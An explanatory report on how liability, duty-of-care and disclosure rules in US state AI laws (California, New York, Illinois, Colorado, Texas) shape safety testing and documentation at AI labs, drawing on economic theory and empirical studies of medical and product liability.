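# How liability and duty-of-care rules in US state AI laws affect safety testing and documentation at AI labs

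## Which state AI laws bind developers, and what do they ask for?

Much of the US law that requires AI companies to take care comes from the states. Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on the subject since 2024. Older law, which state courts developed case by case, also lets people sue whoever injured them through carelessness or a defective product.

Some of the new statutes bind the *developer*, the company that builds an AI system, and others bind the *deployer*, the company that uses the system on people, for example to screen job applicants. Three apply only to the few firms that train the largest general-purpose models. These firms are usually called AI labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A law that applies to these labs may change what they test before releasing a model, or what they record about those tests, or neither.

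### Duties, defences and who can sue

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused an injury. In a case against an AI developer, that comparison is largely about which tests a reasonable company would have run and how it would have acted on the results.

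Under *strict product liability*, the maker of a defective product in principle pays for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every precaution. Courts usually recognise three kinds of defect: a mistake in making a particular item, a dangerous design, and a missing or inadequate warning. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing mistakes. Courts in many states judge a design by whether the maker could have adopted a safer one at reasonable cost, and a warning claim usually depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the risk. Evidence about testing is therefore relevant to design and warning claims.

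A *disclosure rule*, by contrast, requires a company to give certain information to the government, its customers or the public, but lets the company decide its level of safety. A company that tests very little can comply with a pure disclosure rule by disclosing that.

The practical effect of a duty depends on the defences that come with it, which can turn an open-ended duty into something close to a checklist. An *affirmative defence* lets a defendant escape liability, even if the accusation is true, by proving a specified ground. A *rebuttable presumption* is something a court assumes until the other side disproves it. Colorado's first AI statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or SB 24-205, contained both. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care against *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful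 worse treatment of a protected group, or worse results for it, caused by an automated system. A developer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it gave deployers certain documentation, published a summary of its systems and how it managed their risks, and told the attorney general within 90 days about discrimination that came to light. It also had an affirmative defence if it followed a recognised risk-management framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations.

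A state attorney general can sue for civil penalties even if no one has been hurt, but the office has a limited budget and many other laws to enforce. When Colorado replaced its 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), legislators gave the department of law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

Most of the AI statutes do not allow private suits, in which an injured person seeks damages. Such suits can also lead to discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. For a lab, those may include internal test results, chat logs and emails. Texas and Colorado limit enforcement further by generally giving a company 60 days to *cure* a violation, meaning to fix it after a warning, before the attorney general can sue.

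### What safety work at a lab consists of

A lab starts testing a model well before the public sees it. In *capability evaluations*, staff measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a computer network, or work for long stretches without supervision. *Misuse evaluations* measure whether it does so when a user asks and its protections are switched on. The results can differ, because a model may contain detailed information about nerve agents but refuse to provide it. In *red-teaming*, testers inside or outside the company, often with the help of other AI models, act as attackers and look for requests that get around the protections.

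Those protections are the *safeguards*. Labs build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as separate programs that screen questions and answers, limits on who may use the strongest versions, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Monitoring* continues after release, when the lab watches for abuse by users. Labs also monitor models used inside the company, where a model may have access to valuable systems long before customers can use the model.

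To decide whether to release the model, managers in a well-run process compare the test results with thresholds the company set beforehand. They then release the model, hold it back, or add safeguards and test again. At release, the lab usually publishes a *system card*, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. If something goes wrong later, staff begin *incident response*. They find out what happened, contain it, tell whoever needs to know, and fix the cause.

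AI companies test for more than catastrophic risks. A company that sells hiring software may compare how often its tool selects men and women, and a company that runs a chatbot may test how it answers a teenager who talks about suicide. Different laws affect each kind of test.

Every step also leaves records, few of which are public. A lab that publishes a hundred-page system card also has test plans, raw transcripts, drafts, version logs and notes from the meeting where the release was approved. A statute may require the card without affecting the other records, but plaintiffs in a lawsuit may obtain those records and use them instead of the card.

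### The statutes

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern for state laws on the largest AI models. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the third law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026.

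All three laws use nearly the same definitions. A *frontier developer* is one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws address *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was already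 public in much the same form.

These thresholds exclude most of the harms that ordinary people sue over. If a chatbot contributes to one death, that is far below the threshold of 50, and bias in a hiring tool is well outside the definition.

The three laws require large frontier developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. These developers must also publish a *transparency report* with each new model, and a system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under those clauses for breaking these rules.

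The penalties are modest for a large company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", though an attorney general could allege several violations at once. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, but California also lets a safety worker who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger sue and recover legal fees.

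None of the three laws imposes a general duty of care. The California and New York legislatures wrote in their opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but attached no penalty to the phrase. All three states provided that the new duties add to existing law and preserve existing remedies. An injured person can therefore still sue for negligence, but must rely on existing law for the duty of care.

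The Illinois General Assembly set January 1, 2028 as the start date for only two of the developer's duties, the framework and a yearly independent audit. The other duties begin in 2027, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, also describes two waves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists transparency reports and incident reports in the same sentence as the framework, after the words "beginning January 1, 2028", so readers could easily take the 2028 date to cover those reports too. During 2027, a large frontier developer must summarise for Illinois the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This gap probably matters little, because California already requires one.

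Colorado and Texas regulate a much wider set of companies and require less of each. Colorado dropped the duty of reasonable care when it replaced its 2024 act. From January 2027, the new law applies to developers whose products help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, medical care, schooling or public benefits. They must give deployers documentation on intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and must keep records for three years. A general-purpose chatbot can be exempt if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. This exemption will probably cover many of the big labs' products.

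The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that deliberately encourages suicide, violence or crime. Unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The law does not require testing, but a developer that discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, has a defence. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can also demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and a list of known limitations, so records may matter even where the law does not require them.

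Two other laws mainly apply to companies in roles other than developer. Illinois HB 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act and binds employers that use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. It affects developers only through their customers. California SB 243 binds operators of *companion chatbots*, systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user. It applies to a lab when the lab runs such a service itself. Unlike most of these statutes, SB 243 allows users injured by a violation to sue.

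| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Core obligation | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
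| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts January 1, 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but with 72 hours for most incident reports; file a statement of ownership | Attorney general; a new state office for ownership statements | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for ownership statements | As in New York |
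| Colorado SB 24-205 | Replaced in May 2026, after a federal court blocked enforcement | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation in general, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Developers and deployers of systems that influence important decisions about people | Developers: document the system for deployers and keep records | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure | As for SB 24-205 |
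| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers and deployers active in Texas | Do not build or use AI with certain harmful intentions | Attorney general, after 60 days to cure | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured; $40,000 a day for a continuing one |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Employers | Do not use AI with discriminatory effect; tell workers about its use | State human rights agencies; private complainants | No separate AI penalty; remedies under the Human Rights Act |
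| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; keep a protocol for suicidal users; protect minors | Injured users | No cap: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

### Four ways to press on a developer

These laws, and the court-made law behind them, regulate developers in four ways. Some set a *standard of conduct*, such as Colorado's abandoned duty of reasonable care or the Texas ban on intentional discrimination, though a company can meet the Texas standard without running any tests. Some require *disclosure*. The frontier laws require frameworks and transparency reports, and Colorado now requires documentation for deployers. Some require *reports to outsiders or checks by them*, such as incident reports to a state office or audits that compare a lab's practice with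 its promises. Others impose *liability for harm*, through negligence, product liability and the right to sue under SB 243, and mostly leave the developer to decide which precautions are worth their cost.

One statute can combine several of these. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it also penalises a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer writes the standard of conduct that the state can enforce against it, so it has some reason to be careful about how much it promises.

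## Does the threat of liability make firms test more?

Economists usually assume that companies compare the cost of a precaution with the damages they can expect to pay without it. Testing is an unusual precaution because it prevents harm only if the company fixes the problems it reveals. A company concerned solely with liability will pay for a test only if it would act on a bad result and doing so would save more than the test and the fix cost.

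Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of harm to other people. A test that always finds the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing the flaw costs $2 million. A developer that tests pays $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of paying another $2 million, so it pays $1.2 million on average. The cost of not testing depends on the law and on the developer's wealth.

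| Legal position | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; victims recover all of the harm | $1.2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability; victims recover a tenth of the harm | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Liability only for flaws the developer knew about | $1.2 million | Nothing | No |
| Negligence; the court expects a reasonable developer to test | $1.2 million | $5 million | Yes |
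| Strict liability; the developer has only $10 million | $1.2 million | $1 million | No |

A developer could easily end up paying for only a tenth of the harm it causes. That would happen if half of the victims could trace their injury to the AI system, 40 percent of those sued, and half of those won. For this test to be worthwhile to the developer, it must expect to pay for at least 24 percent of the harm ($1.2 million divided by $5 million).

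A much weaker threat of liability is enough to make the developer fix a flaw it already knows about. Even if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, leaving the flaw in place costs the developer $5 million, while fixing it costs $2 million. Fixing the flaw saves money whenever the developer expects to pay for more than 4 percent of the harm. Between 4 and 24 percent, liability makes the developer repair known flaws but not look for unknown ones. Companies that patch a problem after a lawsuit may be in this position, so their patches are poor evidence that they search harder before release.

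Real tests also miss flaws. If the test finds the flaw only half the time, testing is worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay for at least 44 percent of the harm. Tests for rare or unexpected behaviour in AI models are often unreliable in this way, so liability gives developers less reason to run them than to run more reliable tests.

### When ignorance is free

In the third row of the table, a developer is liable only if it knew about the problem, so it saves $1.2 million by not testing. The Texas act comes close to this rule because it focuses on intent. It makes testing less risky by giving developers a defence when they find their own violations, but a developer that never tests faces little liability anyway.

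Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory of liability and precaution. His *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compares how different rules affect a company's willingness to learn about the dangers it creates. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it has reason to investigate whenever the information is worth more than it costs. Under negligence, if the court asks only whether the company took sensible precautions given what it knew, the company can lower its obligations by knowing less. If the court also asks what the company should have found out, failing to test can itself be negligent. Under that version of the rule, a developer that skips a $1.2 million precaution against $5 million of expected harm would lose.

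American courts generally apply the more demanding version to manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an influential asbestos case from 1973, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A plaintiff suing an AI developer may still have trouble using that duty, because they have to show which test a reasonable developer would have run and that it would have revealed the flaw in time. This is easier to show for a widely used test than for one that researchers invented after the accident.

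Testing also creates records that a plaintiff may later use against the developer, a cost that the worked example does not include.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

The frontier laws rely mostly on disclosure. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Shavell and the Stanford economist A. Mitchell Polinsky give a reason to expect disclosure rules to discourage testing, even though a company with more tests has more to show. They model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers in the model know the average danger but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested.

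If disclosure is voluntary, firms can publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Customers are only partly suspicious of firms that publish nothing, because some of them never tested and have nothing to hide. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. Fewer firms then pay for tests, because they could no longer withhold a bad result.

For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and no one is liable for the harm. The firm earns $25 million if customers know the product is harmless, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $12.25 million if they think the odds are even. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $14.5 million on average, so the test is worth $2.25 million to it.

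If disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test, half of those that test find a danger and stay silent. The firms that never tested are silent too, so two-thirds of the silent firms' products are dangerous. Customers who work this out buy less, and a silent firm earns $9 million. A firm that tests earns $25 million half the time and $9 million the other half, or $17 million on average. That is $8 million more than it would earn without testing, so it would run a $5 million test that it would skip under compulsory disclosure.

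Let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers expect harm h. Under compulsory disclosure, the test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is the average profit when customers know the facts minus the profit when they assume the average risk. The test is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can hide a bad result, and because customers are suspicious of a firm that publishes no good result, which lowers its profit.

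Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society, depending on the costs and on demand. Compulsory disclosure lets customers make better use of whatever information exists. Their result is the same under negligence as under no liability, because in their model firms take the care the law requires and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so news about risk does not affect what they buy.

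The discouragement also disappears if a government can require the testing as well as the disclosure, but real testing rules tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a federal rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not to test them for a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last.

In their model, customers avoid a dangerous product because they fear for themselves. The risk that a chatbot might help a stranger build a weapon gives a business less reason to cancel its subscription. News about catastrophic risk, good or bad, would therefore probably affect sales less than in their model, so disclosure to customers alone gives a lab little reason either to test or to avoid testing. Bad results may still hurt the lab if they draw the attention of regulators, journalists or lawyers.

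California can penalise a lab for dropping a test it promised in its framework, so any discouraging effect on testing should appear earlier, when the lab drafts the framework.

### Harms larger than the firm

The developer in the last row of the table would test if it had more assets. It can lose no more than the $10 million it has, so a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm gives it an expected loss of only $1 million. Testing costs $1.2 million, so the developer would need at least $12 million in assets for testing to be worthwhile.

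Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay a judgment "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) finds that under strict liability, such defendants take too little care whenever their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Negligence rules work somewhat better because a company that meets the legal standard of care isn't liable, so even one that could pay only part of the damages may find the standard worth meeting. Below a certain level of wealth, the company no longer has enough incentive to meet it.

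A company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets.

The frontier laws address harms of this size. Their threshold for a catastrophic property loss is twice the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". Even a very rich lab faces the same limit if the disaster is big enough. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to lose only $10 million of its own money. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify.

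Shavell (2005) studied two responses to companies that could not pay for the harm they cause, which are to keep them out or to make them buy insurance. A minimum asset requirement gives owners more to lose, but it can also exclude small companies whose activities are worth the risk. Compulsory insurance provides the money to pay damages, although no private insurer could cover a trillion-dollar disaster. Its effect on precaution depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company may become even less careful than it was without insurance. An insurer of AI labs would want to see test results before it set a price, and could become an important customer for safety testing.

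Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Victims cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the courts, so Weil would have courts award damages earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a related kind, the developer would pay for that accident plus punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for the larger risk it took. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

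Polinsky and Shavell similarly argued in a 1998 article on punitive damages that if a company escapes payment nine times in ten, courts should multiply the damages by ten when it is caught. Suppose the system in the trillion-dollar example also has a 1 percent chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million. To make the developer bear the full $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident, a thousand times the victims' loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio between punitive and compensatory damages would be constitutional.

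A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. And the method works only if smaller accidents with the same causes usually happen before a disaster. Where they do, Weil's rule would give labs a strong reason to test for early signs of catastrophic failure, because even a minor accident could be ruinous. None of the frontier laws contains such a rule.

Harm too large for a company to pay for is one of four considerations that *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) uses to compare controlling danger through lawsuits with controlling it through rules set in advance. Liability looks better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts act only when someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise even companies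 that would never have caused an accident. Regulation looks better when companies could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the victims are scattered or cannot prove the cause.

These considerations mostly favour liability when a chatbot injures an identifiable user, because the lab knows far more than any state official about how its model works and can usually pay. For catastrophic risk they conflict. The lab still knows more, which favours liability, but it could not pay for the damage, which favours rules set in advance. Officials are badly placed to write those rules, and the frontier laws therefore have each lab write its own enforceable framework. Preserving existing rights to sue also makes economic sense, because the threat of damages can lead some companies to do more than a modest legal minimum.

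### Evidence from medicine and manufacturing

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence about testing. Doctors who fear malpractice suits may order extra tests and procedures, a habit known as defensive medicine. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) reviews several studies of what happened when US states changed their liability rules. One of them, Kessler and McClellan (1996), found that spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5 to 9 percent after states limited malpractice liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. This suggests that liability had led doctors to provide extra care that did little for these patients.

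A lab that feared lawsuits might likewise add tests that would look good in court but find little. How liability affects testing depends largely on the standard the court applies. Another study from the same review, Frakes (2013), found that treatment rates changed substantially after states began judging doctors by national standards of care instead of local ones, which suggests that doctors move towards whatever standard the courts use. AI developers do not yet have a settled standard, but courts could come to adopt the tests described in leading labs' published frameworks.

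Studies of how liability affects manufacturers have mostly measured innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US firms in different industries between 1984 and 1987, using the cost of product-liability insurance to measure the threat each firm faced. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised research spending by 15 percent relative to the size of the business. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as expected if firms were trying to design safer products. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative.

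An industry with dangerous products may pay high premiums and also do a lot of research for unrelated reasons, which weakens the comparison. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo had a better chance of isolating the effect of liability, because states changed their laws at different times. They matched US medical instrument patents from 1985 to 2005 to the inventors' home states, and compared patenting before and after states capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. Patenting fell by about 14 percent under the caps, with most of the drop coming after five years. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps should not have affected, showed no such fall.

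Galasso and Luo explain the result through demand. Liability fell on the doctor who used the device, and a doctor worried about lawsuits will pay for equipment that makes a bad outcome less likely. A cap on damages reduces that demand. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly changed in dentistry and optics, which supports this explanation.

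Similarly, a hospital or employer that is liable for an AI system it uses may demand test results from the developer, even if the developer is hard to sue. Liability can also have non-financial consequences. Doctors usually have insurance against damages, but they still lose time and reputation in a dispute. In one study, the average American physician spent about 11 percent of a forty-year career with a malpractice claim open.

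Liability can also fall on a company that earns too little from a product to justify the risk. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied the aftermath of a failed jaw implant. Its manufacturer went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for it. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, because the possible damages far exceeded their profits from that small market. Galasso and Luo found a large fall in innovation among implant makers compared with other technologies. Patenting of the polymers did not change significantly, so the suppliers had protected themselves by leaving the market, and the device makers bore the loss.

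When a customer builds a medical or hiring product on a lab's general-purpose AI model, the lab is in a similar position to DuPont. It could respond to liability by testing the model for that use or by forbidding the use. Colorado's exemption for general-purpose chatbots rewards labs for forbidding it.

The most recent of these studies, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. It matched the mass lawsuits patients brought against them with their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lawsuits stayed active for about seven years on average, and during that time a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the affected category. Rivals in the same category also slowed down, though by less. Product introductions in other categories did not fall, patenting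 continued, and companies resumed introducing new products soon after the cases ended.

Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by the share of reported problems that involved death or injury. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. But some of the delay may have had little to do with safety work. Lawyers advise clients to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI lab that wanted to add a safeguard during a case could get the same advice.

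In the same study, Galasso and Luo found that the public availability of reports about medical device problems substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. For two decades, the FDA had kept such reports for about 100 categories of device in an unpublished database. The finding suggests that an AI incident report may affect a lab more if plaintiffs' lawyers can read it.

None of these studies counts safety tests, and their measures of innovation fit AI badly. Labs spend most of their research money on making models more capable, so a 15 percent rise in research spending could leave safety testing unchanged. Labs also have little reason to patent red-teaming methods, which they may publish freely or keep secret. The evidence on device safety is more relevant, but it shows that litigation improved the products of companies already testing under a regulator's rules. Makers of high-risk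 devices had to satisfy the FDA before selling them, while American AI labs release their models without that kind of approval.

AI developers can also postpone safety work more easily than device makers, because a lab can change a model or its filters overnight, while a device maker may have to recall thousands of implants. In a theoretical model by Chen and Hua (2012), which Galasso and Luo describe, firms can invest in safety before a sale or fix problems afterwards. As liability rises, investment before the sale first falls and then increases. A lab that can repair its model cheaply after release may therefore respond to moderate liability with better monitoring and faster repairs, without testing more beforehand.

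### Is product liability worth its cost?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, Harvard Law Review, 2010) argues that liability for widely sold products may cost too much to justify, even if it makes some of them safer. Makers of these products already have reason to be careful because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set safety standards. Most victims also have some insurance of their own. Polinsky and Shavell weighed the remaining benefit of liability against its legal costs, which they estimated at roughly a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. They reviewed evidence on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found little sign that liability had made any of them safer.

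John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, both tort scholars, replied in the same volume with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that evidence from three products was far too thin to support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that lawsuits can reveal hidden risks, while regulators miss dangers and customers often lack the information to punish a careless manufacturer. The two pairs of scholars disagreed about the purpose of the law as well. Polinsky and Shavell consider a lawsuit useful if it prevents harm or compensates for it cheaply enough. Goldberg and Zipursky think that anyone a company has wrongfully injured is entitled to hold it to account, even if the case doesn't make other customers safer.

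The safety part of this dispute depends on how well reputation and regulation work without lawsuits. Reputation can have a strong effect. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that news coverage of radiation accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, especially in features that reduce radiation. AI companies' customers can also react to a publicised failure, but they have difficulty judging a model's safety beforehand, and they do not bear most of the harm if it helps someone attack strangers. Regulation is also weaker for AI than it was for Polinsky and Shavell's three products. Small aircraft and vaccines need federal approval before sale, and cars have to meet federal safety standards. The frontier laws leave the content of the tests largely to the labs, so lawsuits could change AI testing more than they could change the testing of aircraft or vaccines.

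## Have rules against algorithmic discrimination changed what gets tested?

Employers were measuring bias in hiring decades before they used AI to hire, so lawmakers had an established way to test for discrimination that they could require AI companies to use, but few required it. Colorado passed the most demanding state law but repealed it before it took effect, and the states whose rules are in force mostly let companies decide whether to test. The best evidence on compulsory bias testing therefore comes from New York City, which has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023.

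### How companies measure bias

The most common measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a program that screens job applications passes 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, an unequal result that the employer may have to justify. To reach 0.8 in this example, the program would have to pass 40 percent of women.

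The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the program passed 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a gap like that often arises by chance. With the same pass rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The ratio can also be high when most people pass, even if rejection rates differ greatly. A tool that passes 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often as men.

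The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool is right about the people it scores. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers could find the error only because they had health records to compare with the scores.

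They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. This was a search for a *less discriminatory model*, one that does the job about as well with less inequality. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such models are often available, because developers can usually build many models for the same task that are equally accurate but treat groups differently.

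Suppose the developer of the hiring program trains a second version that is just as accurate and passes 36 percent of women and 44 percent of men. Its impact ratio is 0.82, and if equal numbers of men and women apply, it passes as many people as the first version. The developer would not find this alternative by calculating the ratio for the first version alone. Searching for one adds work during development because the company must train and compare several versions.

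Under federal employment law, a plaintiff can successfully challenge even a job-related selection test by proving that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less discriminatory results. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. Lawyers disagree about whether that ruling also applies to choosing between models before anyone has used them, so a cautious company may decide not to search for a less discriminatory model.

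### What Colorado's 2024 law would have required

Colorado's first AI act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), would have given developers a strong reason to test for algorithmic discrimination. Its duty of reasonable care covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a developer could not have avoided it by staying ignorant of a problem that a sensible company would have looked for.

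Developers also had to give customers documentation describing how they had evaluated the system for discrimination before selling it, how they had examined the training data for bias, and what they had done to reduce the risks. The act did not name a test or set a minimum impact ratio. But a developer that had run no evaluation would have had none to describe, and might have lost the presumption of reasonable care that came with compliance.

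Deployers had more to do. Each had to run a risk-management programme that specified its processes and staff, and complete an *impact assessment*, a written analysis of a system's purpose and whether it risked discriminating. The assessment had to include any metrics the deployer used to evaluate the system and describe how the deployer monitored it in use. Deployers had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system, and also check each system for discrimination annually. A business with fewer than 50 employees was exempt from much of this if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data.

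An employer would have struggled to complete such an assessment without the developer's help, so the act required developers to supply the necessary information where feasible. This requirement would probably have done more to encourage testing than the attorney general could, because hundreds of customers would have asked for the same figures every year.

The duty to report discrimination to the attorney general made testing somewhat riskier, since a company that never tested for it would have had less to report. But the risk was limited, because bias that a developer found before release did not trigger the notice, and the act excluded a company's self-testing from its definition of discrimination. Documentation that the attorney general demanded was also exempt from public-records requests.

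The affirmative defence rewarded testing more directly. To qualify, a company had to find and fix the violation through red-teaming, internal review or user feedback, and also follow a recognised risk standard. The act named the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both describe how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but neither sets a maximum level of bias. A company that followed them would have kept records of its process and probably run some tests, but it could have chosen easy tests.

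### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite concern that it could hamper the state's AI industry, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. In his signing letter, he objected that the act regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. In August 2025, legislators moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

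Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court on April 9, 2026. It argued that the Colorado act would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law.

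Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case because the legislature was considering a replacement for the act. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. Under the order, companies would face no penalty for violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

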